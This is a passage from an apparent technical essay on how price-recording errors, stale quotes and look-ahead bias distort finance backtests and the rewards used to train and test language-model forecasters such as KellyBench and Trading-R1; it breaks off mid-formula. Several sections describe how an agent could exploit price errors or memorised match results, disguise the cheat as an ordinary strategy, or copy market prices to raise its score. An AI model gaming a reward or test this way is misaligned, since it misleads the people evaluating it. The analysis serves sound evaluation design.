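In 2003 Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson tested whether put-call parity had held near the peak of the dot-com bubble, using closing prices for 9,026 pairs of options on three days in February 2000. Parity failed for 36% of the pairs on Internet stocks and 23.8% of the others. They took this as evidence that pessimists had been unable to sell Internet stocks short and so could not bring their prices down.

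Battalio and Schultz (2006), in *Options and the Bubble*, showed that most of the violations came from the data. The database paired option quotes posted at 4:02 p.m. with the stock's last trade, which took place no later than 4:00 and sometimes hours earlier. On an average day that February, quotes changed between 4:00 and 4:02 for about 32% of the options on their Internet stocks, and the midpoint of those options moved by 1.44% on average. Market makers also had no duty to trade at their closing quotes the next day.

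Battalio and Schultz obtained time-stamped option quotes from a large market maker, covering 14 Internet stocks and 35 others on 86 trading days from January 31 to June 7, 2000. They compared each stock with its synthetic version at the end of every minute, which gave 2.49 million comparisons. They then discarded quotes at which nobody was obliged to trade. Some were "locked", with the bid equal to the ask, or "crossed", with the bid above the ask. Others had very wide spreads or came from periods when the exchange had declared a fast market and suspended the usual guarantees.

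They applied this second step only when the synthetic share was cheaper than the real one, because limits on short selling can't explain the reverse. The table therefore shows those cases separately.

| Apparent violations of put-call parity | Internet stocks | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Closing prices, both directions (Ofek and Richardson) | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Quotes matched to the minute, both directions | 22.2% | 14.7% |
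| Matched quotes, synthetic share cheaper | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| The same, without unusable quotes | 1.0% | 1.6% |

After the cleaning, violations were rarer for Internet stocks than for other stocks, the reverse of the original result. Even the uncleaned data showed a sign of bad quotes, because the price gaps ran in both directions and limits on short selling produce gaps in only one. The synthetic share was cheaper in 225,090 cases and more expensive in 206,280.

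Battalio and Schultz's study covers only heavily traded options, and just two of its 14 Internet stocks were ever hard to borrow. In 2004, Ofek, Richardson and Robert Whitelaw had reported larger gaps between synthetic and actual stock prices for stocks that were hard to short. For those stocks, one synthetic price in 20 was at least 5.1% below the stock price, compared with at least 1.5% for stocks that were easy to short. Their study also used closing prices, but timing errors would explain the difference only if they were larger for hard-to-borrow stocks. In Battalio and Schultz's data, selling a synthetic share raised 0.6% less than selling the real one when the stock was hard to borrow, and 0.2% less otherwise. There was probably a small real effect in a few stocks, far short of violations in a third of all cases.

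The timing problem returned in later research that used option prices to predict stock returns. *Informed Trading in Options or Price Pressure in Stocks* (2016) reports that a strategy based on the gap between the option-implied and traded stock price earned 0.82% the next day after adjusting for risk. The paper links this largely to temporary pressure on the stock price. In *Better Opt Out*, Honarvar and Howard (2025) found that such signals worked far less well after 2008, and that earlier tests had used option and stock prices from different times, so their simulated trades relied on information that was not yet available.

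### The largest gaps were the least reliable

In the options data, larger apparent profits were more likely to come from unusable quotes. Ignoring gaps of a cent or two as possible noise and keeping only the large ones would therefore have raised the share of errors. After unusable quotes were removed, 30% of the cases with an apparent profit of 1 to 5 cents a share remained, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 20 cents and under 3% of those with more than $1. Most of the gaps above $1 occurred when the stock's own quotes were crossed. Battalio and Schultz think that almost all of the remaining profits were illusory too, partly because the quote system sometimes fell behind and partly because a trader would have needed to complete several trades before the prices moved.

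Their filters are safe in a backtest because they use only quotes from the moment of the trade, which a trader could also have checked. Filters that use later prices can remove real losses. Suppose a strategy buys a bond at $100, and the next month's record shows $20. A researcher who deletes the pair as an obvious error may have deleted a real default, and with it the strategy's worst loss.

*Too Good to Be True*, by Duarte, Jones and colleagues, studies backtests that used information from after the trade. LeCompte reports in *Look-ahead Bias in Option Trading Backtests* that correcting the problem cut the average monthly return of one option strategy from 2.27% to 0.10%, and of another from 1.52% to 0.19%. Burke reports in *When Research Promises the Impossible, Investors Pay the Price* that Duarte advises using filters sparingly, because those meant to remove data errors can themselves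 rely on information from after the trade.

### A forecaster that knows only the market price

A forecaster that picks its trades by apparent edge also picks out recording errors, and requiring a minimum edge can select for larger ones. Suppose each recorded price differs from the true market price by a random amount, spread evenly between 4 cents too low and 4 cents too high. A forecaster that knows only the true market price will buy when the recorded price is too low and sell when it is too high.

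On paper, the forecaster gains the full size of the error on each trade, an average of 2 cents a contract. If it trades only when the gap is above 3 cents, the remaining errors are between 3 and 4 cents, and its average gain rises to 3.5 cents. At true market prices, it would gain nothing with or without this filter. The filter also skips three quarters of the contracts, so the total paper profit over 100 contracts falls from $2.00 to about 88 cents. Filtering therefore raises a score based on profit per trade but lowers one based on total profit.

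Filters can still help a forecaster with some real skill. Suppose it also knows whether the event's probability is 1 cent above or 1 cent below the true market price. If it trades every contract, it makes 2.125 cents on paper but only 0.25 cents at true prices, because the recording error often makes it trade in the wrong direction. With the 3-cent filter, it makes 4 cents on paper and 1 cent at true prices, so three quarters of the paper profit is still false. The filter helps here because no error exceeds 4 cents, so a gap above 3 cents can arise only when the error and the forecaster's knowledge point in the same direction. In the options data, errors had no such limit, and the largest gaps were nearly all errors. A minimum price for trades, which some forecasting tests use against freak quotes, would block some of the worst cases but not errors of a few cents.

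A program in training can profit from errors in recorded prices without knowing the true market price. By trying many policies, it can happen on a profitable one, such as buying after a recorded fall, that requires no view about the event. Random outcomes slow this down. A contract near 50 cents wins or loses about 50 cents, so it takes about 2,500 independent trades for an average gain of 2 cents to be two standard errors above zero. For a gain of 3.5 cents, it takes about 800. If a training run contains that many trades, the program can learn the policy.

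Researchers have done a similar search by hand, testing one signal after another on the same price data. In *Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis*, a later version of their bond paper, Dickerson and colleagues re-examined 108 such signals. After they corrected the price errors and the filters that used later returns, most signals no longer earned a statistically significant return beyond the reward for bond-market risk.

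## One-share bets on Polymarket questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model without showing it any prices and used simulated trades only to evaluate it afterwards. The model therefore couldn't learn to exploit errors in the recorded prices, though those errors could still distort the calculated profit.

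The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is fairly small at 14 billion parameters. For each question, the model read news headlines and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)². The training set contained 10,000 Polymarket questions. A second experiment added 100,000 questions written by a language model from sources such as news articles. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes over questions with known outcomes led to severe over-fitting. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, again used proper scoring rules as the reward.

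Training with the Brier reward had a version of the GRPO problem from the first section. A confident wrong forecast should lose far more reward than a confident correct one gains, and dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks that difference. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. The most accurate forecasts came from ReMax, a related method that subtracts a learned baseline and doesn't divide. Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven ReMax forecasts for each question.

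### A profit from a less accurate forecaster

The test set had 1,265 Polymarket questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on February 19, and left out questions with no trading volume. For each question, the simulation compared the model's probability p with the last quoted market price m. If p was higher, it bought one share at m plus one cent. If p was lower, it bought one share of the opposite outcome at 1 − m plus one cent. The extra cent covered fees and slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get. The simulation held every share until the question resolved.

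The model's Brier score of 0.190 was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, but worse than the market's 0.151. The model still made a simulated profit of $52 from betting on all 1,265 questions, a 12% return on shares that cost $433, while o1 made $39.

Each winning share pays $1, so the model must have collected $485 by winning 485 bets, or 38% of the total. It lost most of its bets but made money because its shares cost an average of only 34 cents, including the extra cent. The low average suggests that it mostly bet on outcomes traders considered unlikely.

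As in Gu and colleagues' example, a forecaster can profit despite a worse Brier score than the market's if its forecast and the true frequency are both above or both below the market price. Suppose every contract costs 33 cents, the events happen 38% of the time, and the model always predicts 58%. The model is 20 points from the true frequency and the market only 5, so the model's expected Brier score is worse by 0.0375. Yet each share it buys costs 34 cents, including the extra cent, and is worth 38 cents on average. The actual averages were similar, with the model's Brier score worse by 0.039 and a profit of 4.1 cents a share.

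If the prices were recorded correctly, the model's forecasts contained a little information that the market prices lacked. Moving every price about 5 points toward the side the model bet on would have lowered the market's Brier score from 0.151 to about 0.148, but choosing the size of that adjustment would have required knowing the outcomes.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole profit. Before the extra cent, each bet gains or loses the distance between the price and the outcome, so the average squared gain equals the market's Brier score, 0.151. If the 1,265 bets were independent, the total profit would have a standard error of about $14 and a 95% range of roughly $25 to $79. The true range is somewhat wider, because some questions probably concern the same event, such as those about neighbouring temperature ranges for one city on one day.

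Most of the profit came from markets priced between 40 and 60 cents. An earlier version of the paper, with 3,132 questions, showed a similar pattern. When the favourite was priced at 50–65 cents, the model's bets won about 10 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The advantage was 4 points at 65–80 cents and zero above that. Turtel and colleagues suggest that prices in markets with a strong favourite may have reflected later news than the model had. A price near 50 cents can also mean that few people have traded yet, in which case the model may have been beating a price that contained little information.

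### How much unrecorded cost would erase the profit

The profit is 4.1 cents a share after the one-cent charge. This profit would disappear if the average share cost about 5 cents more than the recorded price, instead of 1 cent more.

In a typical active market, a trade costs about one cent per share. Qin and Yang (2026) report in *Polymarket-v1 Database* that Polymarket collected no fees before January 2026, so only the spread and outdated prices matter for a test from 2025. Their median estimates of the cost of a trade range from 0.7 cents in crypto markets to 1.6 cents in sports. In Dubach's order-book data from early 2026, the median spread for contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents was about 2 cents, so a buyer paid about one cent above the midpoint.

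But the break-even test depends on the average cost, which a few very expensive markets can raise a lot. If four bets in five cost one cent and the fifth cost 20 cents more, the average would rise by 4 cents and nearly all the profit would be gone. Dubach found some markets with wide spreads. For contracts between 30 and 40 cents, the median spread was about 9 cents, and a quarter of the markets had spreads of roughly 27 cents or more, although only 21 markets were in that price range. All of Dubach's markets had either very high volume or at least 100 trades in four weeks. Turtel and colleagues required only some trading volume, so their test may include much thinner markets.

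A real trader could skip any share whose ask exceeded the model's estimate of its value, so the break-even figure applies to the rule of betting on everything. The earlier version of the paper also tested a selective rule, which bet only when the expected gain exceeded the model's calibration error (the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened). This rule made $127 on 2,193 bets, or 5.8 cents a share, so it could absorb somewhat higher costs. If the calibration error came from the test questions themselves, a trader could not have known the threshold when placing the bets. The effect on profit was probably small, since the threshold is a single number for each model.

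### What the displayed price means

The paper doesn't define "last quoted market price", and there are several candidates. Polymarket's data service provides the midpoint, the price on each side of the order book and a price history as separate figures. If m was the price on the website (the midpoint, or the last trade when the spread exceeds 10 cents), the one-cent charge would be accurate for some purchases and far too low for others:

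| Bid and ask | Last trade | Displayed price | Cost in the simulation | Cost of buying at once | Unrecorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49¢ and 51¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ | 51¢ | 51¢ | 0¢ |
| 34¢ and 40¢ | 35¢ | 37¢ | 38¢ | 40¢ | 2¢ |
| 45¢ and 55¢ | 48¢ | 50¢ | 51¢ | 55¢ | 4¢ |
| 30¢ and 50¢ | 32¢ | 32¢ | 33¢ | 50¢ | 17¢ |

The third row uses the widest spread at which the website still shows the midpoint. Even if every market had that spread, the unrecorded cost would have been 4 cents a share, just under the profit of 4.1 cents. So if the simulation used displayed prices, unrecorded costs could erase the profit only if a fair number of markets had wider spreads. In those markets, the website shows the price of the last trade, which may be days old and may lie outside the current bid and ask.

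New markets are especially prone to this. A Polymarket market opens with no price and gets its first when one person's offer for Yes and another's for No add up to $1. That price can reflect the opinions of just two people. Turtel and colleagues drew each forecast date at random between the market's opening and its scheduled close, so some forecasts fell soon after the opening. Their volume rule, as stated, would even keep a market whose first trade came after the forecast.

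Readers can check how old a last-trade price was, but usually not what the bid and ask were at the time. Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, and Qin and Yang's archive has 1.2 billion time-stamped trade records from November 2022 to April 2026. But Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and, as Qin and Yang explain, keeps no permanent record of the quotes, so old quotes survive only if someone saved them at the time. Dubach's archive of quotes starts in February 2026, about a year after the dates in the paper's sample questions.

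Turtel and colleagues have published their test questions, so another researcher could match them with the trade records and recalculate the profit, excluding markets that had gone, say, a day without a trade. This check would be useful but imperfect, because a price becomes stale when news breaks, which can happen minutes after a trade or not for days.

### What the one-share limit fixes

A single share nearly always fits within the best offer. In Polymarket's example, a buyer can get 4,200 shares at 40 cents before the price rises to 43. The one-share limit therefore removes the problems of depth and market impact. It also caps the gain from any freak quote at less than a dollar, whereas a forecaster with no size limit could make all its profit from one such quote.

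The gains from many bad prices could still add up. If a contract is worth 50 cents but its recorded price is 5 cents, a simulated purchase gains 44 cents after the charge. About 118 such errors, in 9% of the test questions, would produce a gain of $52.

Small errors in recorded prices matter much less here than in the stock studies. The gap in Brier scores implies that the model's forecasts typically differed from market prices by about 20 points or more, so an error of a few cents, such as bid-ask bounce, seldom changes which side the model takes. Suppose a model's forecasts contain no information and are spread evenly from 40 points below the true price to 40 points above it. If the recorded price is 3 cents too low, the model buys 54% of the time, sells the rest of the time, and gains an average of 0.2 cents per bet. If the price is 20 cents too low, it buys 75% of the time and gains an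 average of 10 cents.

These figures rest on the assumption that the errors are unrelated to the news. When the last trade predates the headlines, the model will be on the profitable side more often, and limiting each bet to one share doesn't change that.

### Guards against late news

The paper takes several precautions to keep later information away from the model. Every forecast date in the test set falls after the last training question resolved, so the training outcomes can't include later news. The headlines predate the forecast date, and the market price is recorded at the cutoff for the model's prompt. The search service dates articles only to the day, so the model's news could be up to a day older than the price. This puts the model at a slight disadvantage unless the recorded price was itself old.

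Turtel and colleagues also limited the test to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, because otherwise a question's presence in the test set could reveal its answer. For example, if researchers assembled a test set in March from resolved questions only, a question on whether something will happen by December would be included only if the event had already happened.

They also had o3, another OpenAI model, look for headlines containing information that wasn't yet available on the forecast date, and dropped the questions with such headlines. This guards against misdated articles only when o3 recognizes the leak. Leakage through search is a bigger risk when a model can browse the web itself, which the forecasting model couldn't do.

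### Polymarket-Sim scores forecasts without trades

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Polymarket-Sim, a test for agents (here, language models that search the web before they answer). Despite its name, the test involves no trading, so it has no fill rule or bet sizes. Its main comparison with the market, Alpha, is the market's Brier score at the submission deadline minus the agent's, so an agent as accurate as the market scores zero.

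Each day the test takes 30 questions on heavily traded Polymarket events due to resolve the next day. It later drops questions whose market price at the deadline already implied a nearly certain outcome. No agent beat the market's Brier score of 0.134 on the questions from August 31 to September 5, 2026. The best agent, DeepForecaster-PPO, scored 0.147, for an Alpha of −0.012, but with 126 questions that small gap could be chance. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored 0.205.

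Alpha involves no trades, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could have bought at the midpoint. It is also a proper score, like the Brier score, because the agent's answer can't change the market's score. A stale price would raise every agent's alpha equally and leave the ranking unchanged. In a trading simulation, a wrong price can change the ranking because it rewards whichever forecasters happen to be on the right side of it.

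However, Alpha can miss useful information. The model that made $52 would have had an Alpha of −0.039 on its own test questions, so bets on forecasts with a negative Alpha can still make money.

Agents can also improve their Alpha by looking up the market price. One agent first gave a 4% chance that someone would say "Leprechaun" in a television episode. It raised this to 94% after learning that a main character was half leprechaun and finding a high price for Yes on Polymarket, which it explicitly used. An agent that copied the price at the deadline would have an Alpha of zero, better than every agent in the test. With one-share bets, an agent that copied the price would lose the one-cent charge each time, or $12.65 on average over 1,265 questions.

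## Recorded prices as the training reward: KellyBench and Trading-R1

Turtel and colleagues kept prices out of training, so their model could not learn from errors in them. When the reward contains recorded prices, a model can learn to exploit those errors, and how much it can gain depends on the limits on its bets. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) built such a reward from football betting odds. Unlike one-share bets, their reward favours honest probabilities, but it barely limits the size of a bet.

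### A football season at saved odds

In the KellyBench simulation, a language-model agent bets on matches throughout a season of the Premier League, England's top football division. On each matchday the agent sees the fixtures and the closing odds, which bookmakers offered shortly before kick-off. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether the match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It has to place at least one bet per matchday, though a penny is enough. To find good bets, it writes prediction programs that use match results since 1993 and player statistics since 2008. After the agent has bet, the simulation settles the bets, releases the day's results and moves to the next matchday.

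KellyBench uses the 2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21 seasons for training and the 2023–24 season, which has 120 matchdays, for testing. Grady and colleagues report how existing models did on the test season but do not describe any training runs of their own.

Decimal odds give the amount a winning £1 bet returns, including the stake. Betting at odds of 8.0 is therefore the same as paying 12.5 pence for a claim that pays £1 if the bet wins, which implies a probability of 12.5%. The implied probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to more than 100% because the bookmaker charges a margin. For the first match of the test season, Burnley against Manchester City, the odds were 1.67 on three or more goals and 2.2 on two or fewer. A bettor who put £59.88 on the first and £45.45 on the second would collect £100 whatever happened, after paying £105.33. The extra 5.3% is the margin, and it costs a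 bettor with no edge an average of about 5% of each stake. Margins in the available data ranged from 2% to 7%, and Grady and colleagues chose odds with margins near the middle of that range.

The reward for a matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll W:

r = log(W after settlement / W before the bets).

A season's rewards add up to the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the initial one. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, staked £28 of its £220 bankroll on the Burnley match and lost the full £28, for a reward of log(192/220) = −0.136.

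### Why honest probabilities earn the most

The logarithm connects the reward to Kelly staking, a rule for sizing bets that John L. Kelly published in 1956. Suppose the odds are fair, with no margin, so the implied probabilities q add up to 1. A bettor splits the whole bankroll among the possible outcomes, with a fraction b(x) on outcome x. If x happens, the bankroll is multiplied by b(x)/q(x), so the reward is log b(x) − log q(x).

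Kelly's rule is to divide the money in proportion to one's beliefs, so b(x) = p(x). The reward is then

r = log p(x) − log q(x).

The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, but higher log scores are better. The reward is therefore the forecaster's log score minus the market's. The forecaster can't change the market's score, so its expected reward is highest when it bets according to its true beliefs. The bankroll's logarithm grows on average only if the forecaster's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, as measured by the log score.

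The bettor doesn't have to cover every outcome. If an event has a price of m and the bettor's probability p is higher, dividing the bankroll by Kelly's rule has the same result as staking a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) on the event and keeping the rest in cash. The stake therefore depends on the belief, whereas a paper trade with a fixed maximum size is the same for every belief above the price. The difference shows in the example from Gu and colleagues, where the market price is 50% and the true probability is 60%:

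| Forecaster's belief | Share of bankroll staked | Expected profit on one contract | Expected log-wealth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0¢ | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 10¢ | +0.020 |
| 70% | 40% | 10¢ | −0.002 |
| 90% | 80% | 10¢ | −0.291 |

The forecaster who believes 90% bets so heavily that its bankroll shrinks over a long series of such bets.

A margin weakens this result slightly. At a 5.3% margin, each side of an even contest costs about 52.65 pence instead of 50. Anyone who puts a side's chance of winning between 47.35% and 52.65% does best not to bet, so all beliefs in that range earn the same reward. Acting on an honest belief is still never worse on average than acting on a false one.

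### The value of a stale price

The derivation works for any recorded price, including a wrong one. Suppose news has come out that makes an event 99% likely, but the recorded price is still 40 cents. At fair odds and with Kelly stakes, the expected reward is

0.99 × log(0.99/0.40) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.60) ≈ 0.86.

At a current price of 97 cents, the same formula gives about 0.009. The forecaster reports the same honest 99% in both cases, but one bet at the stale price earns as much as 93 bets at the current price. A proper score discourages exaggeration, but a high total can still come from betting at stale prices rather than from forecasting well.

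If the odds are fair and every bettor stakes the full Kelly amount, a stale price doesn't change the ranking of forecasters, as with Polymarket-Sim's Alpha. But many bettors stake only a fraction of that amount in case their probabilities are wrong. With the stale price, a bettor who puts the probability at 99% and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount expects a reward of 0.31, which is 0.55 less than a full Kelly bettor with the same belief. With the current price, the gap is only 0.006. Stale prices thus give heavier bettors an advantage. The models in KellyBench used many different staking rules, so a wrong price could change their order.

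KellyBench limits a stake only to the size of the bankroll. In the stale-price example, Kelly's rule puts 98% of the bankroll on one event, and each win multiplies the bankroll by almost 2.5. Ten such bets have a 90% chance of all winning, which would turn £220 into £1.9 million. The simulation would accept every stake at the recorded odds, with no allowance for the bettor's own effect on them. Grady and colleagues note that Bill Benter, who ran a computer betting system on Hong Kong horse races, limited his stakes to allow for that effect. Ignoring it makes little difference with bets of a few pounds, but the reward depends only on the ratio of final to initial wealth, so it would be the same for an agent that started with £220 million and staked the same fractions of its bankroll.

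A lack of stake limits can also magnify mistakes. In one run, the simulation accepted a malformed command from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 that bet 98% of the model's bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton.

### Results for models and people

Grady and colleagues ran five leading models of early 2026 through the test season five times each. They also gave two people a week each to build a betting strategy, and ran Dixon–Coles, a 1997 statistical model that estimates each team's strength.

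| Bettor | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Bets per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with two years' experience of football models | +5.1% | one run | one run | 39 |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | one run | one run | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
| Dixon–Coles | −15.4% | one run | one run | 249 |
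| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

Only 3 of the 25 model runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. On the bets they placed, all five models had worse log scores than the market, which Grady and colleagues consider the main reason for the losses. Poor staking added to the losses. In seven runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it.

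The margin could explain much of the loss in the two best cases. A bettor with no edge who staked 2% of the bankroll on each of 115 bets would lose about 11% on average. The ranking near the top is also uncertain, because the test covered only one season and a few bets could decide a run. GPT-5.4's best run made about £75 on its initial £220, but £78 came from a single winning bet at odds of 10. The profitable human strategy had a 38% chance of losing money over its 39 bets, even by its own probabilities. The difference between the best two models and the worst is much clearer.

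The human result suggests that the agents could have made better use of their data. Experts from betting funds helped write a 52-point checklist for judging strategies. The experienced human scored 73% on it, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 26.5%. Three further runs of Opus that were given the checklist in advance had a mean return of −0.7%.

Before the season began, most agents tested their prediction programs by simulating bets on past matches at recorded odds, and the results misled some of them. One Opus run found a return of 9,858% because its program had already learned from the matches used to test it. The same strategy returned 21.5% in the simulated season. Seven of the 25 runs had some leakage of this kind in their tests or predictions.

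### Odds that include the line-ups

Badly stale odds are probably rare in KellyBench. Grady and colleagues describe the Premier League as one of the most efficient betting markets, and closing odds contain almost everything the public knew before the match. But closing odds have the opposite timing problem, because they are newer than the agent's information. By the time the odds close, the teams may have announced their line-ups and bettors may know that an important player is injured, but the agent sees the resulting odds without the line-ups.

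An agent that ignores this fault will mistake the effect of news on the price for an edge. Suppose a team's chance of winning was 60% until its best striker dropped out, and the closing price is now a correct 50%. An agent that still believes the chance is 60% stakes a fifth of its bankroll on the team. At fair odds, it would break even on average under a reward linear in profit, but under the log-wealth reward it loses 0.020 on average, about as much as it would have gained if 60% had been right.

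The agent can reduce the damage by treating the odds as evidence. If it moves its estimate halfway to the market, to 55%, it stakes a tenth of its bankroll and its expected loss falls to 0.005. Grady and colleagues make a similar point in defence of the benchmark. Benter combined his own model with the public odds, which contained information he lacked, and bet only where an edge remained. One Opus run rebuilt its prediction program in this way after a heavy loss on the first day, and nearly broke even over the season. This result fits the arithmetic, though it comes from a single run. Saving the odds before the teams announced their line-ups, or giving the line-ups to the agent, would remove the fault itself.

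### Results the models already know

The second timing fault is potentially far more serious. All five models' training data extends past the end of the 2023–24 season, so it may include the results. While planning a bet, GPT-5.4 wrote that "the actual result of Burnley vs Man City was 0-3 away". It added that it had to rely on a proper model, and then followed its prediction program.

An agent that remembered the 0–3 score could have bet on three or more goals at odds of 1.67. Staking its whole bankroll would have gained it 67% on the first match, and doing the same with ten remembered results at those odds would have multiplied the bankroll by about 170. Replacing the odds with better ones would not help, because the information cutoff is later than the match.

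Grady and colleagues rely on several safeguards:

- They instruct agents to follow a rules-based strategy and not to bet on intuition. Agents that disobey face a ban and the loss of their bankroll.
- They block internet access, so an agent can't look up results. Three attempts to connect lead to disqualification.
- They advise anyone who runs the benchmark to read the agents' records and disqualify those that ignore the rules.
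- They plan a live version, with matches that haven't been played yet, for when models start to do well.

KellyBench gives three reasons to think that this has been enough so far. The agents' records show no convenient changes of strategy before particular matches. The models lose money, which would be strange if they were using the match results. Their strategies are also too crude to suggest that they could hide cheating well.

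The losses are good evidence against heavy use of remembered scores, because remembering just a few would produce an enormous profit. They are weaker evidence against slight use, which might reduce a loss from 15% to 8%. This evidence will disappear as models improve, because a high return could come from either skill or memory.

An agent could also cheat without breaking the rules. Grady and colleagues point out that the season was unusually high-scoring, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and had 82 draws instead of the usual 97. An agent that remembered this could leave out the usual adjustment for draws without giving a reason. Even more simply, it could adopt a rule of betting on three or more goals. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts, about 50% of matches reach three goals at the historical average and 64% at that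 season's. The rule would look like an ordinary strategy, and it would be profitable until bookmakers adjusted their odds.

The danger is greater in training than in testing. Models may have memorised the results of the three training seasons too, and rewarding successful bets on remembered scores would strengthen the behaviour that the instructions forbid. Grady and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge whether each bet follows from the agent's rules and penalise those that don't, but the environment they released omits this penalty by default.

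### Trading-R1 limits what one trade can earn

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used later stock prices as a training reward but limited how much a single trade could earn. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on news, company accounts and recent prices for 14 heavily traded US stocks and funds. The model writes an analysis and ends with one of five decisions: strong sell, sell, hold, buy or strong buy. Each decision corresponds to a portfolio weight, so the model can't place a huge order when its edge appears huge.

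An early version, Trading-R0, calculated its reward directly from returns. Let e be the stock's later return minus the market's, and let s be the trade size, from −2 for a strong sell to +2 for a strong buy. If the trade is in the right direction, the reward is

b × (1 − | |s| − I | / 2) × min(1, |e|/u) − κ.

b sets the scale, I is the trade size that the price move warranted (0, 1 or 2), u is the price move at which the reward stops growing, and κ is a fixed trading cost. Trades in the wrong direction incur a penalty, and the total is clipped to a fixed range.

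Suppose b is 1, u is 5%, κ is 0.05, and moves below 1% warrant no trade. A correctly sized purchase before a 2% gain earns a reward of 0.35. If a recording error makes a stock seem to double, a strong buy earns 0.95, or 2.7 times as much. If the reward were the logarithmic return, the error would earn about 35 times as much as the 2% gain. Limiting the reward's growth therefore restricts what the model gains from one erroneous price, but the model can still collect that reward each time such an error occurs.

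With these settings, the trading cost κ means an ordinary purchase earns nothing unless the stock beats the market by more than 0.5%, which would remove the gain from price errors of a few cents in a $100 stock. κ is the same for every trade, which hardly matters for stocks like Apple and Nvidia, whose spreads are usually tiny. But for thinly traded event contracts, a fixed cost could be far too low, like Turtel and colleagues' one-cent charge.

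Xiao and colleagues abandoned Trading-R0 because training was unstable when they combined the market reward with rewards for well-organized text. The model learned to fill the required sections with boilerplate. For Trading-R1, they moved the market reward to a separate training stage and based it on matching a label. To make the label, they combine a stock's returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, each divided by its recent volatility. The highest 15% of values become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the lowest 3% "strong sell". An exact match scores 1, the right direction with the wrong strength scores 0.75, and the worst mistake scores −2.25. An abnormal price can change the label, but the reward for matching it is at most 1.

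The model can raise this reward by favouring "buy", even if it can't predict prices. According to the paper's reward table as labelled, a model that always answers "buy" would average −0.06, compared with −0.33 for always "hold" and −0.92 for always "sell". Xiao and colleagues chose this tilt toward buying deliberately because large US companies have tended to rise, and they acknowledge that their choice of stocks and years adds to it.

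The labels may also have a timing error. The text describes them as based on future returns, but the printed algorithm compares each day's smoothed price with its value 3, 7 and 15 days earlier. If the training code does the same, the model is rewarded for recognizing a trend that has already happened, and it could work out much of the answer from the 15 days of prices in its prompt.

In a simulated test covering June to August 2024, Trading-R1 gained between 2.4% and 8.1% on each of six stocks and funds. Xiao and colleagues excluded those months from training, but the training data continued until May 2025, so the model had already been trained on nine months of later prices, news and company reports. This is less direct than remembering a football score, but the model could still have learned which companies had done well.

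### The price-taker assumption

Both reward designs assume that the agent is a price-taker, a trader whose orders have no effect on the price. Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*. Their trading programs decide each day whether to bet on a rise or a fall in Bitcoin or Tesla stock, or stay out. The training reward is the logarithmic growth of the account minus that of the asset. Subtracting the asset's growth removes much of the noise from the reward. It doesn't change which strategy is best, because the program can't affect the asset's price, just as subtracting the market's log score doesn't change the best strategy in the Kelly derivation.

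The program receives a day's closing price and then trades at that same price. Each change of position incurs a 0.2% charge during training, but not in the final test. *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a more cautious price in a reward for choosing stock-picking signals. Its simulated orders incur fees and trade at a volume-weighted average price, so one odd trade has little effect on the price used.

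In Neagu and colleagues' training, a program could put its whole account into each position, and its trades didn't affect the price however large the account grew. One program's account grew by 256,989% on Bitcoin's price history from 2014 to 2022, which would turn $100,000 into about $257 million. On prices from August 2025 to April 2026, the same program lost 33.8%, almost exactly as much as someone who held Bitcoin throughout.

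## Bet sizes without market impact, in archives and with real money

Rewards that treat the forecaster as a price-taker leave out market impact, the effect of its own bets on the price. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu and colleagues calculate how much a forecaster earns if it bets more when it disagrees more with the market, and how much market impact reduces that profit. They tested their betting rule on an archive of forecasts and then with $200 of real money.

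### Two sources of profit

Let m be the market price, y the outcome (1 or 0), p the true probability and r the probability the forecaster reports. For the Brier score, Gu and colleagues' rule is to buy

s = 2(r − m)

contracts, or to sell if the number is negative. Before any market impact, the profit is s(y − m), which splits into two parts:

2(r − m)(y − m) = [(m − y)² − (r − y)²] + (r − m)².

The part in square brackets is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so it is positive when the forecaster was more accurate. The other part is the squared gap between the report and the price, which is never negative. For example, a forecaster who reports 60% at a price of $0.50 buys 0.2 contracts. If the event happens, the forecaster gains 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.10, of which $0.09 is the Brier improvement (0.25 − 0.16) and $0.01 is the squared gap.

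A real order also has an impact cost, L, which is the liquidity loss from the first section. The full formula is

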